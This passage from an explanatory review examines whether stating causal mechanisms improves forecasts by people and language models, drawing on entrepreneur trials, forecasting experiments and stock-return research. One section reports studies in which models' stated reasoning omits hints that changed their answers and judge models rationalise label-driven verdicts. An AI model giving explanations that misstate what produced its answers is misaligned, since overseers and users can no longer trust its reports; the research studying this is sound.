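The shop can make the comparison in the top row from its existing records, even if it never recorded loyalty. If customers buy at a steady rate from week to week, it will find 23.75% and 9.17%. The middle row would show a gap of 2 points. Neither account is exactly right, but the second is much closer. The bottom row shows that the 25.75% forecast will fail once the team changes how it picks customers.

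Each mechanism therefore implies when the relationship should stop holding, includes an assumption that someone can check, and yields predictions about other data. A forecast without a mechanism gives the manager no reason to look at the previous week. In a related argument about strategy, Felin and Holweg say that a causal theory leads people to produce data they would not otherwise have.

### Teaching entrepreneurs to state a theory

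The best evidence for requiring a stated mechanism comes from studies of people. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the firms took a business course that covered the same tools, including customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests. Half also learned to write down a theory of why their business should create value for customers, derive predictions from it and test them.

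One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised as products.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere. They asked about revenue and whether the founder had dropped the project or made a major change to its product or target customers. The training raised the share of firms dropping their project by 9.8 percentage points and the share making exactly one major change by 8.3 points. Trained firms were slightly less likely than untrained firms to make more than two major changes.

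Trained firms also earned €6,999 more on average, but that figure is uncertain. Many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four trials (Turin).

Dropping a project helps only if the project was weak. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, followed up 382 founders from two of the trials about five years later. Among founders who dropped a project, those with training had lowered their estimate of its value earlier. The projects they dropped were no better than those dropped by untrained founders, judging by outside funding and experts' scores. By the end, the untrained group had dropped more projects, and a smaller share of its projects had become ventures. Training therefore seems to have helped founders recognise weak projects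 sooner, without making them too critical of good ones.

However, this training combined stating a theory with testing it, and the testing alone might explain the results. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a trial with 151 agribusiness entrepreneurs in Tanzania (*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*). Both groups learned to form hypotheses and gather evidence, but only one group learned to write out a theory of cause and effect first.

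Relative to their starting points, the theory group's cumulative profits were $1,494 higher on average, in a country where the average annual income is around $1,100. The revenue gap was about as large but could have been due to chance. Seven participants with a theory dropped their projects, compared with eight without. These figures exclude four projects with exceptionally large sales. Three were in the theory group, so excluding them probably didn't create the advantage.

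Entrepreneurs in the theory group were also about 20 percentage points more likely to change both their core idea and their operations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that having a theory helped these entrepreneurs see how the parts of the business depend on each other.

It isn't clear how far these results carry over to language models. The entrepreneurs had months to collect evidence with their theories in mind, whereas a model that answers a single prompt collects none. An agent that can query records or run experiments is a closer match. The trials also measured mainly business results, which depend on much more than accurate forecasts.

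### How detail makes a story convincing

Critics start from a rule of probability. Suppose a model explains that a customer will open the email, that it will remind her she needs a winter coat, and that she will buy the coat from this shop and not a competitor. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

Each step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be true. The 51% is the probability that the whole story is true, but she might also buy for some other reason. If she does so in 20% of the cases where the story fails, the probability of a purchase is 51% + 0.2 × 49%, or about 61%. A forecaster can therefore go wrong by overestimating how likely the story is, or by forgetting that the outcome can happen without it.

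In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who was concerned about discrimination as a student. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

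Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimate for both events together was more than three times as high as for the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving forecasters a reason for it.

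Explaining or imagining a possibility can also make people more confident that it is true, according to experiments reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991). Koehler argues that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This affects how they weigh the evidence and what else they look for, so they neglect the alternatives.

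A prompt such as "Explain how the app increases spending" sets the same kind of task, because it tells the model to assume the effect. A company can avoid this by asking for two explanations, the best one with an effect from the app and the best one without. The experiments involved people, so they don't show that a model's confidence would rise in the same way.

### Is it true, did it matter, did it help?

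Debates about stated mechanisms often merge three questions that need different evidence.

| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Is the mechanism true? | Check its predictions against other data or an experiment |
| Did it produce the model's answer? | Change what the model relies on, and see whether its answer and its explanation change together |
| Did writing it improve the answer? | Compare the accuracy of forecasts made with and without it |

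A model can make an accurate forecast but state a false mechanism. As long as the shop keeps its targeting rule, a model can correctly forecast that 25.75% of emailed customers will buy and wrongly attribute that rate to the email's wording. In the simulated systems of ACED-REPAIR, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account.

A model can also state a true mechanism that it didn't use to make its forecast. It might copy 25.75% from the records and then, when the manager asks why, correctly answer that the team writes mostly to loyal customers. If the model had used that knowledge, it would forecast a lower figure for a campaign sent to randomly chosen customers. If it still forecasts 25.75% for such a campaign, it isn't using the mechanism, even though its explanation of the original figure is correct.

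In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that explain people's choices. If one program predicted the choices and another wrote plausible reasons for them, together they would pass tests of accuracy and plausibility, even if neither had identified why people made those choices.

How a model came up with a mechanism matters when a manager uses that mechanism to decide whether to trust the forecast. If the model wrote the mechanism separately from the forecast, confirming that the mechanism is true gives her little evidence that the forecast is right. The mechanism's origin matters little if she only wants ideas to test, since she will test them anyway.

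In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. They also warn that it is unsafe to act on an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. This warning seems too strong for business mechanisms, which a company can often check without knowing anything about the model.

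### Reasons that leave out what changed the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

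Both models date from early 2025, and newer models' explanations may acknowledge hints more often. A company could get a sales forecast that follows a target the manager mentioned, with an explanation that refers only to prices and demand. Geng and colleagues found a different mismatch, in which models identified a flaw in the evidence but gave a verdict that did not account for it.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested models that judge which of two summaries is better. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries, with the same content in different words, so there was little reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program, and also swapped the labels. In another experiment, they padded one summary with redundant text.

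Five small open models judged the summaries in three ways. They gave a verdict with a short explanation, considered four criteria such as accuracy and fluency before deciding, or wrote notes with quoted evidence and then, without changing the notes, scored the summaries from them alone. The table gives the range across the five models.

| | Verdict with explanation | Criteria first | Fixed notes first |
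|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the judge learned the true labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

Considering criteria first made the judges more easily swayed by padding, perhaps because extra words can look like completeness. Requiring reasons before an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasons come from the evidence. Writing down the evidence first and keeping it fixed worked much better.

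Part of that improvement might come from ties, because judges with fixed notes called 82% to 94% of pairs equal when they saw no labels. But judges who considered the criteria first also called most pairs equal, and their verdicts still changed about 80% of the time. The results have no confidence intervals, and larger models may be less easily swayed.

The labels also affected some explanations when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations used language that matched the labels, compared with at most 10% for three of the other models. Explanations that adapt to a label are rationalisations, meaning they are plausible but did not produce the answer.

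### Arguments that convince in either direction

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much a model's arguments sway readers. They paired each of 100 questions about everyday situations with a correct answer and a less plausible one, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The arguments only pointed to circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, and contained no new evidence.

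One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o generated an argument that a bedroom was a good answer because it is private, and another that it was a bad answer because many people share a bedroom.

People gave 3,000 plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and 17 models gave another 13,600. The table shows how the average rating changed compared with when raters saw no argument. It averages the results from two sets of questions and separates OpenAI's models from the rest because an OpenAI model wrote the arguments.

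| What the rater saw | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for a less plausible answer | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Argument for the correct answer | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| Argument against the correct answer | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Both arguments, correct answer | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |

The models responded about twice as strongly as people did to an argument for a less plausible answer. So a company that has one model check another's mechanism may get an approval that mostly reflects good writing. Asking for both sides made the correct answer's rating fall less, but it still fell.

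People also rated correct answers lower after reading arguments for those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes readers suspect it is in doubt. So an explanation doesn't always raise confidence, at least when someone else wrote it.

None of these tests involves forecasts. The hint test used exam-style questions, the judges compared summaries, and the arguments were about everyday situations. The last test also measured only persuasion, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's arguments matched how it would have chosen an answer itself.

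The tests themselves also have problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may give different answers to the same prompt, and that even removing a comma can change its answer. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the hint caused the change, so researchers need to run each version of the prompt more than once. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy, which is another reason to test the requirement before adopting it.

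### What a fair test would need

Whether writing a mechanism improves forecasts is itself a causal question, and an experiment can answer it. The same model should forecast the same outcomes from the same records, with an equal limit on the length of its reasoning. Otherwise a model that writes a mechanism might do better only because it reasoned for longer. Four versions of the task would separate the main possibilities:

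- **Mechanism first:** The model states the steps from cause to outcome and the conditions under which they would fail, then makes its forecast.
- **Other reasoning first:** It writes about as much on past rates and trends, without proposing a cause, then makes its forecast.
- **Mechanism afterwards:** It makes its forecast and then explains it.
- **Replaced mechanism:** It receives a false mechanism in place of its own, then makes its forecast.

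If writing a mechanism helps, the model should forecast better after writing one than after writing other reasoning. If its forecasts don't change when it is given a false mechanism, it probably wasn't using its own either. Wang also recommends a comparison with mechanisms the model writes after forecasting. If readers find these just as convincing as the ones written beforehand, the fact that a mechanism is convincing is no evidence that it produced the forecast.

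Researchers could generate the records from simulated shops, so that they know every true cause. Some shops should contain planted spurious correlations, such as one created by an email that goes mostly to loyal customers and has no effect. In others, the email should work, so that a model can't succeed by always attributing the correlation to a confounder.

The questions should cover periods before and after a policy change, and the prompt should state the change, since a model can't apply its mechanism to a rule it hasn't been given. A test that stopped before the change could favour the wrong forecasts. In the shop, the forecaster who knew the email's true effect didn't beat the one who used the recorded rates until the team started choosing customers at random.

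The test would also need forecasts for about 840 customers to have an 80% chance of detecting that forecaster's lead, which was only 0.0051 on the Brier score and is small compared with the random variation in individual purchases. In a simulated shop, researchers can remove that variation by comparing each forecast with the customer's true probability of buying. They would still need many different shops, because a model's error about how one shop works will be repeated in its forecasts for all that shop's customers.

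## Forecasting experiments with and without causal reasoning

The experiment in *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of stated mechanisms. Six language models forecast the same real events with and without building a causal graph. The graph links dated events, so it serves as a mechanism in another form.

### Forecasting from a date in the past

Researchers who test forecasts on past events can't easily tell whether a model predicted the outcome or remembered it. If they use future events, they may wait months for the answers, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. Chi and colleagues avoid the wait by giving the agent a past date, halfway between the day the question opened and the day it resolved. The agent's search tool returns only articles from before that date. One question, which resolved as "no", was whether ChatGPT would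 reach 1 billion users.

This keeps the agent from looking up the outcome but not from remembering it, so Chi and colleagues also drop any question that opened before the model's training data ended. Working from memory, GPT-5.4 got 69% of 120 questions right. It got 53% right on the 55 that opened after its training data ended, which implies 83% on the other 65. Memory is the obvious explanation for the gap, though the earlier questions may also have been easier.

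Chi and colleagues score each forecaster's graph against a set of key events identified after the question has resolved. One agent collects articles from the whole period and writes an explanation of the outcome. Another turns the explanation into a graph, then rates how strongly each event influenced the outcome in either direction and how confident it is in that rating. The five events with the highest product of the two ratings are the key events. A forecaster's graph gets credit for each key event it contains if the wording is similar and the dates are within seven days of each other.

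This answer key is rough. Human annotators checked 492 of its events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or didn't match its source, and they couldn't decide on the rest. They did not check every arrow. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, provides some outside support for the graphs. On 81 questions, the combined effect of the events matched the direction of the market's price movement 75% of the time. Even so, the score mostly measures how much a forecaster's graph overlaps with an account that another language model wrote in hindsight.

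### Better graphs, no better forecasts

The table covers 525 combinations of model and question. The Brier scores are simple averages of the six models' scores.

| What the agent had | Correct answers | Brier score | Key events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 58.7% | 0.245 | – |
| Memory and a causal graph | 56.6% | 0.251 | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 0.198 | – |
| Search and a causal graph | 64.4% | 0.215 | 9.8% |
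| Search and a graph, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 0.185 | 14.4% |

Search clearly improved the models' forecasts. Without it, they scored about as well as always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

The graphs didn't help. Among agents working from memory, the graph lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which is well within chance, and three of the six models did better with it. Among agents that could search, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. That is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the 525 combinations as independent, which they aren't, because the same questions recur across models. Researchers usually want about two standard errors before they rule out chance. But all six models got fewer answers right when they built a graph as well as searching, and all six had worse Brier scores, although GPT-5.4's rose only from 0.181 to 0.182. So the experiment is decent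 evidence against a large benefit from causal graphs and weak evidence that they do harm.

If causal graphs do harm forecasts, one possible reason is that building them takes effort away from searching. When an agent had to build a graph, the share of its cited articles that also appeared in the hindsight evidence fell from 62.9% to 58.5%. Chi and colleagues did not compare graph-building with another writing task of the same length, so any harm could come from the extra work rather than the causal content.

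Their own explanation is that a graph helps an agent find relevant events but doesn't show it how to weigh them. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. One day before the outcome, it found 12.6% of the key events, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 13.3%, but it answered 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent that correctly identifies a court ruling, a budget vote and a resignation must still decide whether together they make an event 40% or 70% likely.

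Among agents with search and a graph, correct forecasts came with better graphs. The graphs for correct forecasts contained 10.8% of the key events, compared with 8.0% for incorrect forecasts, and 63% of their sources were relevant, compared with 48%. Easy questions could produce both better graphs and correct forecasts, so this difference doesn't show that good causal reasoning produced the right answers. If a bill has passed both chambers and newspapers have printed the signing date, an agent will find the key events and forecast correctly even if it ignores its graph. Running each agent several times on the same question, and comparing its better graphs with its worse ones, would remove most of the effect of question difficulty.

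The difference is also small. Of the five key events per question, correct forecasts included about 0.54 on average and incorrect ones about 0.40. Strict scoring partly explains these low numbers. Matching by meaning instead of wording raises the average share of key events included from 9.8% to 14.2%, and some key events may not have happened yet on the agent's date. Still, most correct forecasts came with accounts that missed nearly everything in the answer key, just as almost half of the working fixes in ACED-REPAIR came with a wrong explanation.

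### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

A company is more likely to change its prompt than to build a graph tool. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. The plain prompt only asked for a probability. The other 37 each changed one thing, such as by adding "Approach this question step-by-step, explaining your reasoning at each stage."

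| Type of prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | −0.004 | 16.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the two harmful effects at the bottom were statistically significant. The step-by-step result would have looked borderline by itself, but with 37 prompts, chance alone would produce about two results as strong. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so an improvement of 0.011 would be worth having, but this study can't show that the improvement is real.

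Bayesian reasoning means starting from a prior probability and updating it with each piece of evidence. This is good statistical practice, so it is odd that asking for it made forecasts worse. One reason may be that it pushed them further from 50%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.24, and one who says 80% can expect a worse 0.28, because the larger error when the event doesn't happen outweighs the smaller error when it does. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step prompt pushed forecasts almost as far from 50% as "propose, evaluate, select" did, without making them worse.

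None of the prompts included an explicit request for a causal mechanism. The counterfactual prompt probably came closest, and its effect was indistinguishable from zero. Many of the questions also provided little basis for reasoning about mechanisms. One was whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December, and the models had no search tool to find a weather forecast.

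Schoenegger and colleagues then tested longer prompts that combined several techniques, and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably helped. Current models reason at length by default, so telling them to think step by step probably matters even less now.

Both experiments test forecasts of what will happen, whereas a manager usually wants to know what an action would change. As in the shop, a correct mechanism may not improve a forecast until someone changes the rules. A company that regularly runs A/B tests could check, with little extra effort, whether a mechanism helps to predict the effect of an action. Before each test, it could ask a model to forecast the result, with a mechanism in half of the cases and with some other reasoning of the same length in the rest.

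### CHAIN: adding up causal chains

The most favourable evidence for causal reasoning comes from *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that calculates part of its forecast from causal claims in documents. GPT-4o mini reads the documents in advance and lists statements of the form "X causes Y", "X enables Y" or "X prevents Y", each with a strength between 0 and 1, so the forecasting model doesn't have to invent a mechanism. For each question, the system looks for chains of up to four of these statements that end at the event being forecast.

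It then gives less weight to facts that are old and causally remote. If a fact is d links away from the event, up to a maximum of four, its recency weight is

(age in days)^(−d/8)

A fact that is 100 days old keeps its full weight if it concerns the event itself, but its weight falls to 0.32 if it is two links away and to 0.1 if it is four links away. Facts that several documents repeat get a bonus. Each link's weight depends on the facts at its two ends. A chain's confidence is the product of the strengths and weights of all its links, so adding a link can never raise it, which guards against the conjunction fallacy.

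Duplicates are the next problem. Three chains about the same factory delay are not three separate reasons to expect a late launch. If two chains point the same way and have more than half of their links in common, the system keeps only the stronger one. It combines the survivors as if they were independent:

support = 1 − (1 − confidence of chain 1) × (1 − confidence of chain 2) × …

One chain with a confidence of 0.4 gives a support of 0.4, but three of them give 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. The system does this separately for chains that favour the event (F) and chains that count against it (A), and then calculates

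odds of the event = (1 + F)(1 − A) / ((1 − F)(1 + A))

With no chains, the probability is 50%. If nothing counts against the event, a support of 0.4 gives a probability of 70% and a support of 0.78 gives 89%, so leaving in two duplicates would add 19 percentage points.

Finally, the system combines this causal estimate with a forecast the language model makes after reading the retrieved evidence. The causal estimate gets no weight if there are no chains, and at most 60% if there are many strong ones.

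One question was whether IBM would launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. The system found 39 chains, 34 for and 5 against, and calculated a probability of 0.99999. The model's own forecast was 0.60. The blend was

0.6 × 0.99999 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.84

The blend scored well because IBM did launch the product, but 99.999% confidence was not justified. The near-certainty comes from treating the chains as independent. Thirty-four chains with a confidence of just 0.3 each push the support above 0.99999. The filter for duplicates looks for shared links, so it can miss chains that describe the same development in different words. Reports that IBM was expanding in this field are also weak evidence of what it would call the product. If IBM had not launched it, the Brier score would have been almost 1 for the causal estimate alone and 0.71 for the blend.

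The model itself also contributed to the forecast. When Liu and colleagues asked the same model directly, without any documents, it gave the launch a 35% chance. Reading the retrieved evidence raised the estimate to 60%, before any arithmetic on the chains.

### Where CHAIN's improvement comes from

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 128 questions from each of eight forecasting sets. The table shows average Brier scores with DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. Each of the last three rows shows the score with one part of the system removed.

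| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast without documents | 0.235 |
| Average of five forecasts without documents | 0.231 |
| CHAIN | 0.199 |
| CHAIN without weights for age and distance | 0.212 |
| CHAIN without its method of combining chains | 0.208 |
| CHAIN with a fixed blend | 0.202 |

This improvement is large compared with those in the prompt study, and asking the model for five plain forecasts doesn't reproduce it. CHAIN also makes about five model calls per question, but it processes almost five times as much text as the five plain forecasts.

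About three fifths of CHAIN's improvement over asking the model directly came from better calibration. Averaged over three models and all eight sets, asking directly had a Brier score of 0.253 and CHAIN had 0.202. The Brier score combines a penalty for miscalibration with a reward for separating events that happen from events that don't. CHAIN reduced the penalty by 0.031 and increased the reward by 0.019. A much simpler correction, which uses a formula fitted to past questions to move all of a model's forecasts towards or away from 50%, scored 0.237 without causal reasoning or documents.

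Retrieval explains some of the rest. With DeepSeek-V3, the system found no usable chain for 49% of the questions. Its final forecast on those questions was the model's own, so any improvement came from the retrieved evidence or the way the system asked. CHAIN's lead over rival retrieval systems also depended heavily on the quality of the documents. On four of the eight question sets, every system initially searched a general collection assembled for other questions, and CHAIN beat its best rival by 0.029. When Liu and colleagues supplied a few documents on the right subject for each set, the lead shrank to 0.004, although CHAIN remained better calibrated. This test was small, with only 9 to 12 documents in each collection, but it suggests that much of CHAIN's advantage came from handling poor material better.

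The best evidence that causal content matters comes from experiments in which Liu and colleagues altered the graph but not the model's own forecasts. Reversing every arrow raised the Brier score by 0.020 and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. In a graph about a product launch, reversal makes the system collect the consequences of the launch, such as a change in the share price, instead of the reasons for it. But the loss may overstate how much correct arrows add, because a reversed graph supplies misleading chains, which could be worse than having none.

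Shuffling the strengths of the links, however, changed the Brier score by just 0.0002, so it made almost no difference whether the system rated a cause as strong or weak. This gives managers a reason to consider a model's list of causes but ignore any precise-looking numbers attached to them.

CHAIN therefore provides some evidence that causal reasoning improves forecasts, but only for the direction of the links, and with older models. It provides little evidence about asking a model to state its own mechanism, because CHAIN's causal claims come from documents, a fixed formula turns them into a probability, and the blend limits the error when that probability is absurd. A model that writes a causal explanation and then picks a probability has none of these safeguards.

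### Good rationales and good forecasts

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence on a much larger scale. Participants give probabilities for real events and often explain their reasoning. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. They used GPT-4o to score each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as causal reasoning, statistical reasoning and extreme confidence. They then fitted a statistical model to find which patterns were associated with accuracy and combine them into a single quality score, which they tested on forecasts not used to fit the model.

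The quality score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. The first correlation is low partly because single outcomes are noisy. Someone who rightly gives an event a 10% chance will look wrong one time in ten. Averaging over many questions removes much of that noise.

The score was better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues divided the forecasts into nine equal groups by rationale quality and compared each forecast with the median of the 11 before it. On average, forecasts in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than that median, and those in the third-lowest group were 0.04 worse. Above the third-lowest group, better rationales brought little improvement. A manager could use such a score to decide which forecasts to send back, but not to choose between two forecasts with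 sensible rationales.

Causal reasoning did not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. It appeared in 77% of the rationales, while statistical reasoning appeared in 19%. In the formula for the quality score, causal reasoning had a small negative weight for both forecasts and forecasters, but only once the formula accounted for the other patterns. Taken alone, causal reasoning was not negatively correlated with accuracy, so the weight doesn't mean that naming causes made people less accurate. Statistical reasoning also had a weight close to zero.

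Other patterns mattered more. Forecasters did better when their probability matched what they had written, and worse when they oversimplified a complicated situation or ignored how similar cases had turned out. A causal story can easily have both of these faults. For example, "The president needs a win before the election, so the deal will go through" names a cause but leaves out everyone else who has to agree and how often such deals fail.

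Readers of rationales are not always good at telling which forecasts to trust. During the tournament's last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's rationales without seeing the probabilities. Across 5,190 of these rationales, the average ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the quality score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, which was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. In a second study, with questions from 2025, readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the quality score did (0.19 against 0.16), but readers still favoured longer rationales.

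All of these results are correlations, and some forecasters may have settled on a number first and written their reasons afterwards. The results also come from people, who often say so when they forecast on a hunch, and the quality score reflects that. A language model, however, can write a careful and detailed rationale for almost any number. Scoring a rationale costs about a cent, so a company could easily try the method on a model's forecasts. It would first need to check that low-scoring rationales come with worse predictions, using forecasts whose outcomes it already knows.

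## Stock-return prediction as a test of stated explanations

Academic journals have published more than 200 company characteristics that are supposed to predict how a company's shares will perform, most with an explanation of why. Researchers can see how well each one worked from later share prices, typically over about 20 years. Few other fields let researchers compare so many explained predictions with outcomes.

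One such characteristic is asset growth. Companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have lower returns afterwards. To measure this, researchers rank companies by asset growth, buy shares in the slowest-growing tenth and bet against the fastest-growing tenth. The predictor's return is the slowest-growing group's return minus the fastest-growing group's.

The main danger is that a characteristic can appear to predict returns by luck. A common threshold is a t-statistic above 2, which means that the average return is more than twice its standard error. If someone tested 29,000 characteristics that don't predict returns, about 1,300 would still pass, counting both positive and negative average returns.

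### The case for demanding a mechanism

An explanation might help separate lasting patterns from those that arose by luck. The economist John Cochrane wrote in a textbook that the best hope of finding predictors that keep working is to understand the economic sources of risk. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, call this the "Cochrane Conjecture". If some shares return more because they fall furthest in recessions, investors should keep demanding the extra return even after they read about it, because the risk remains. An extra return that comes from investors' mistakes should shrink as traders exploit it, and one that came from luck should disappear.

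López de Prado takes a stronger position in *Causal Factor Investing*. He argues that findings about return predictors, which investors call factors, are likely to be false if they lack a causal theory, because researchers try too many strategies and adjust for the wrong variables.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, give examples of the second problem. In a model of Indian shares, they relate the returns of a liquidity factor to those of a volatility factor and get a coefficient of 0.082. Adding a third factor, sensitivity to the overall market, raises the share of variation the model accounts for from 0.7% to 7.7% but changes the coefficient to −0.036. They think the third factor is a consequence of the other two, so adjusting for it creates a false association, much as surveying only the remaining subscribers did in the software example. An analyst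 who chose the better-fitting model would get the sign wrong.

This example is only as reliable as its causal graph. López de Prado and Zoonekynd drew the graph by running the PC algorithm on the factors' daily returns. The algorithm assumes there are no hidden variables, which is hard to believe of a stock market. They also concede that some models built on associations forecast well, but object that investors using those models can't tell which risks they are being paid to take.

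### Published predictors against mined ones

Chen and his co-authors tested whether stock-return predictors backed by an explanation work better than those without one. They took 242 variables, nearly all from company accounts, and divided them, or their yearly changes, by one another to make 29,315 ratios. Most of the ratios have no theory behind them. For each of about 200 published predictors, the team tested the ratios on data from the same years as the original paper and kept those with a t-statistic above 2. This gave about 6,000 mined predictors for each published one, far more than luck would produce.

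They then scaled every predictor to a return of 1% a month in the original period and measured its returns in the years that followed. The published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average and the mined ones kept 51%, so peer review and economic reasoning added 0.02 percentage points a month.

Mining works only if the data contain real predictors of returns. Chen and colleagues also mined 3,160 portfolios that grouped companies by the letters in their ticker symbols, and the portfolios selected this way later returned about zero. Mining accounting data, by contrast, produced many of the same ideas as academic research. In data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 strongest predictors of returns all fitted themes such as asset growth, share issuance and inventory growth. Academics published several of these themes only in the 1990s and 2000s.

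To see whether the type of explanation mattered, the team read the original papers. Of the 199 predictors, 36 were attributed to risk and 117 to mispricing, while 46 had no settled explanation. Cochrane's argument implies that the risk-based predictors should have lasted best. In the 2024 version of the study, however, they kept about 29% of their returns, compared with 58% for the rest, although the difference was only marginally significant.

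Mathematical models didn't help either. Only 25 predictors had one, and the more elaborate the model, the lower the average later return. One economist argued that companies with a lot of real estate are more vulnerable to bad times, so investors demand a higher return for holding their shares. Her model matched many features of the American economy, but the predictor returned about 0.01% a month from the end of her data in 2005 until 2022. Only six predictors had models of this most elaborate kind, which is too few to show that more rigorous modelling leads to lower returns.

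A revision from December 2025 is more cautious about the differences between groups. The blogger himaginary (2026), in a post also titled *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, quotes the revision's conclusion that published and mined predictors performed about equally well for most types of research, including research with risk explanations or formal models. Only predictors without a settled explanation did somewhat better. Varma, in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, puts their advantage at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure of returns. That advantage may have little to do with the missing theory, because many of these predictors use past share prices, which the accounting ratios leave out, and several price-based predictors have done well.

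### When a correct explanation stops paying

A predictor of stock returns can stop working because its explanation was right. If a paper shows that investors overlook a certain kind of good news, its readers will buy the shares sooner and the extra return will shrink. CFA Institute's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026), a blog post replying to López de Prado and Zoonekynd, makes the general point that using a signal can change the market it describes. A decline in that extra return is therefore weak evidence against an explanation based on mispricing.

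This defence works less well for risk explanations. Investors who learned that certain shares were riskier than they had thought should want a higher return for holding them, so publication should strengthen the predictor. Chen and colleagues infer that the papers either mistook mispricing for risk or found risks that faded. They can't say why returns fell in general, because the effects of publication and better trading technology are hard to separate. Returns on the mined predictors fell about as much, even though most of those predictors were never published, which suggests that publication isn't the whole reason.

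López de Prado could fairly reply that this study doesn't test his proposal, because by his account hardly any of the published papers state a causal graph or propose an experiment that could refute their mechanism. But that reply needs evidence of the same kind, from a large set of predictors that researchers chose with causal graphs and then tested on later returns.

The theories also came from people, in papers published between 1973 and 2016, so the results may not apply to explanations by language models. In the study, explanations did little to identify lasting patterns. Like the forecasting experiments, it provides much less evidence about whether a mechanism helps to predict the effect of an action, since buying a few shares hardly changes their returns.

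### Four explanations for each of 95 signals

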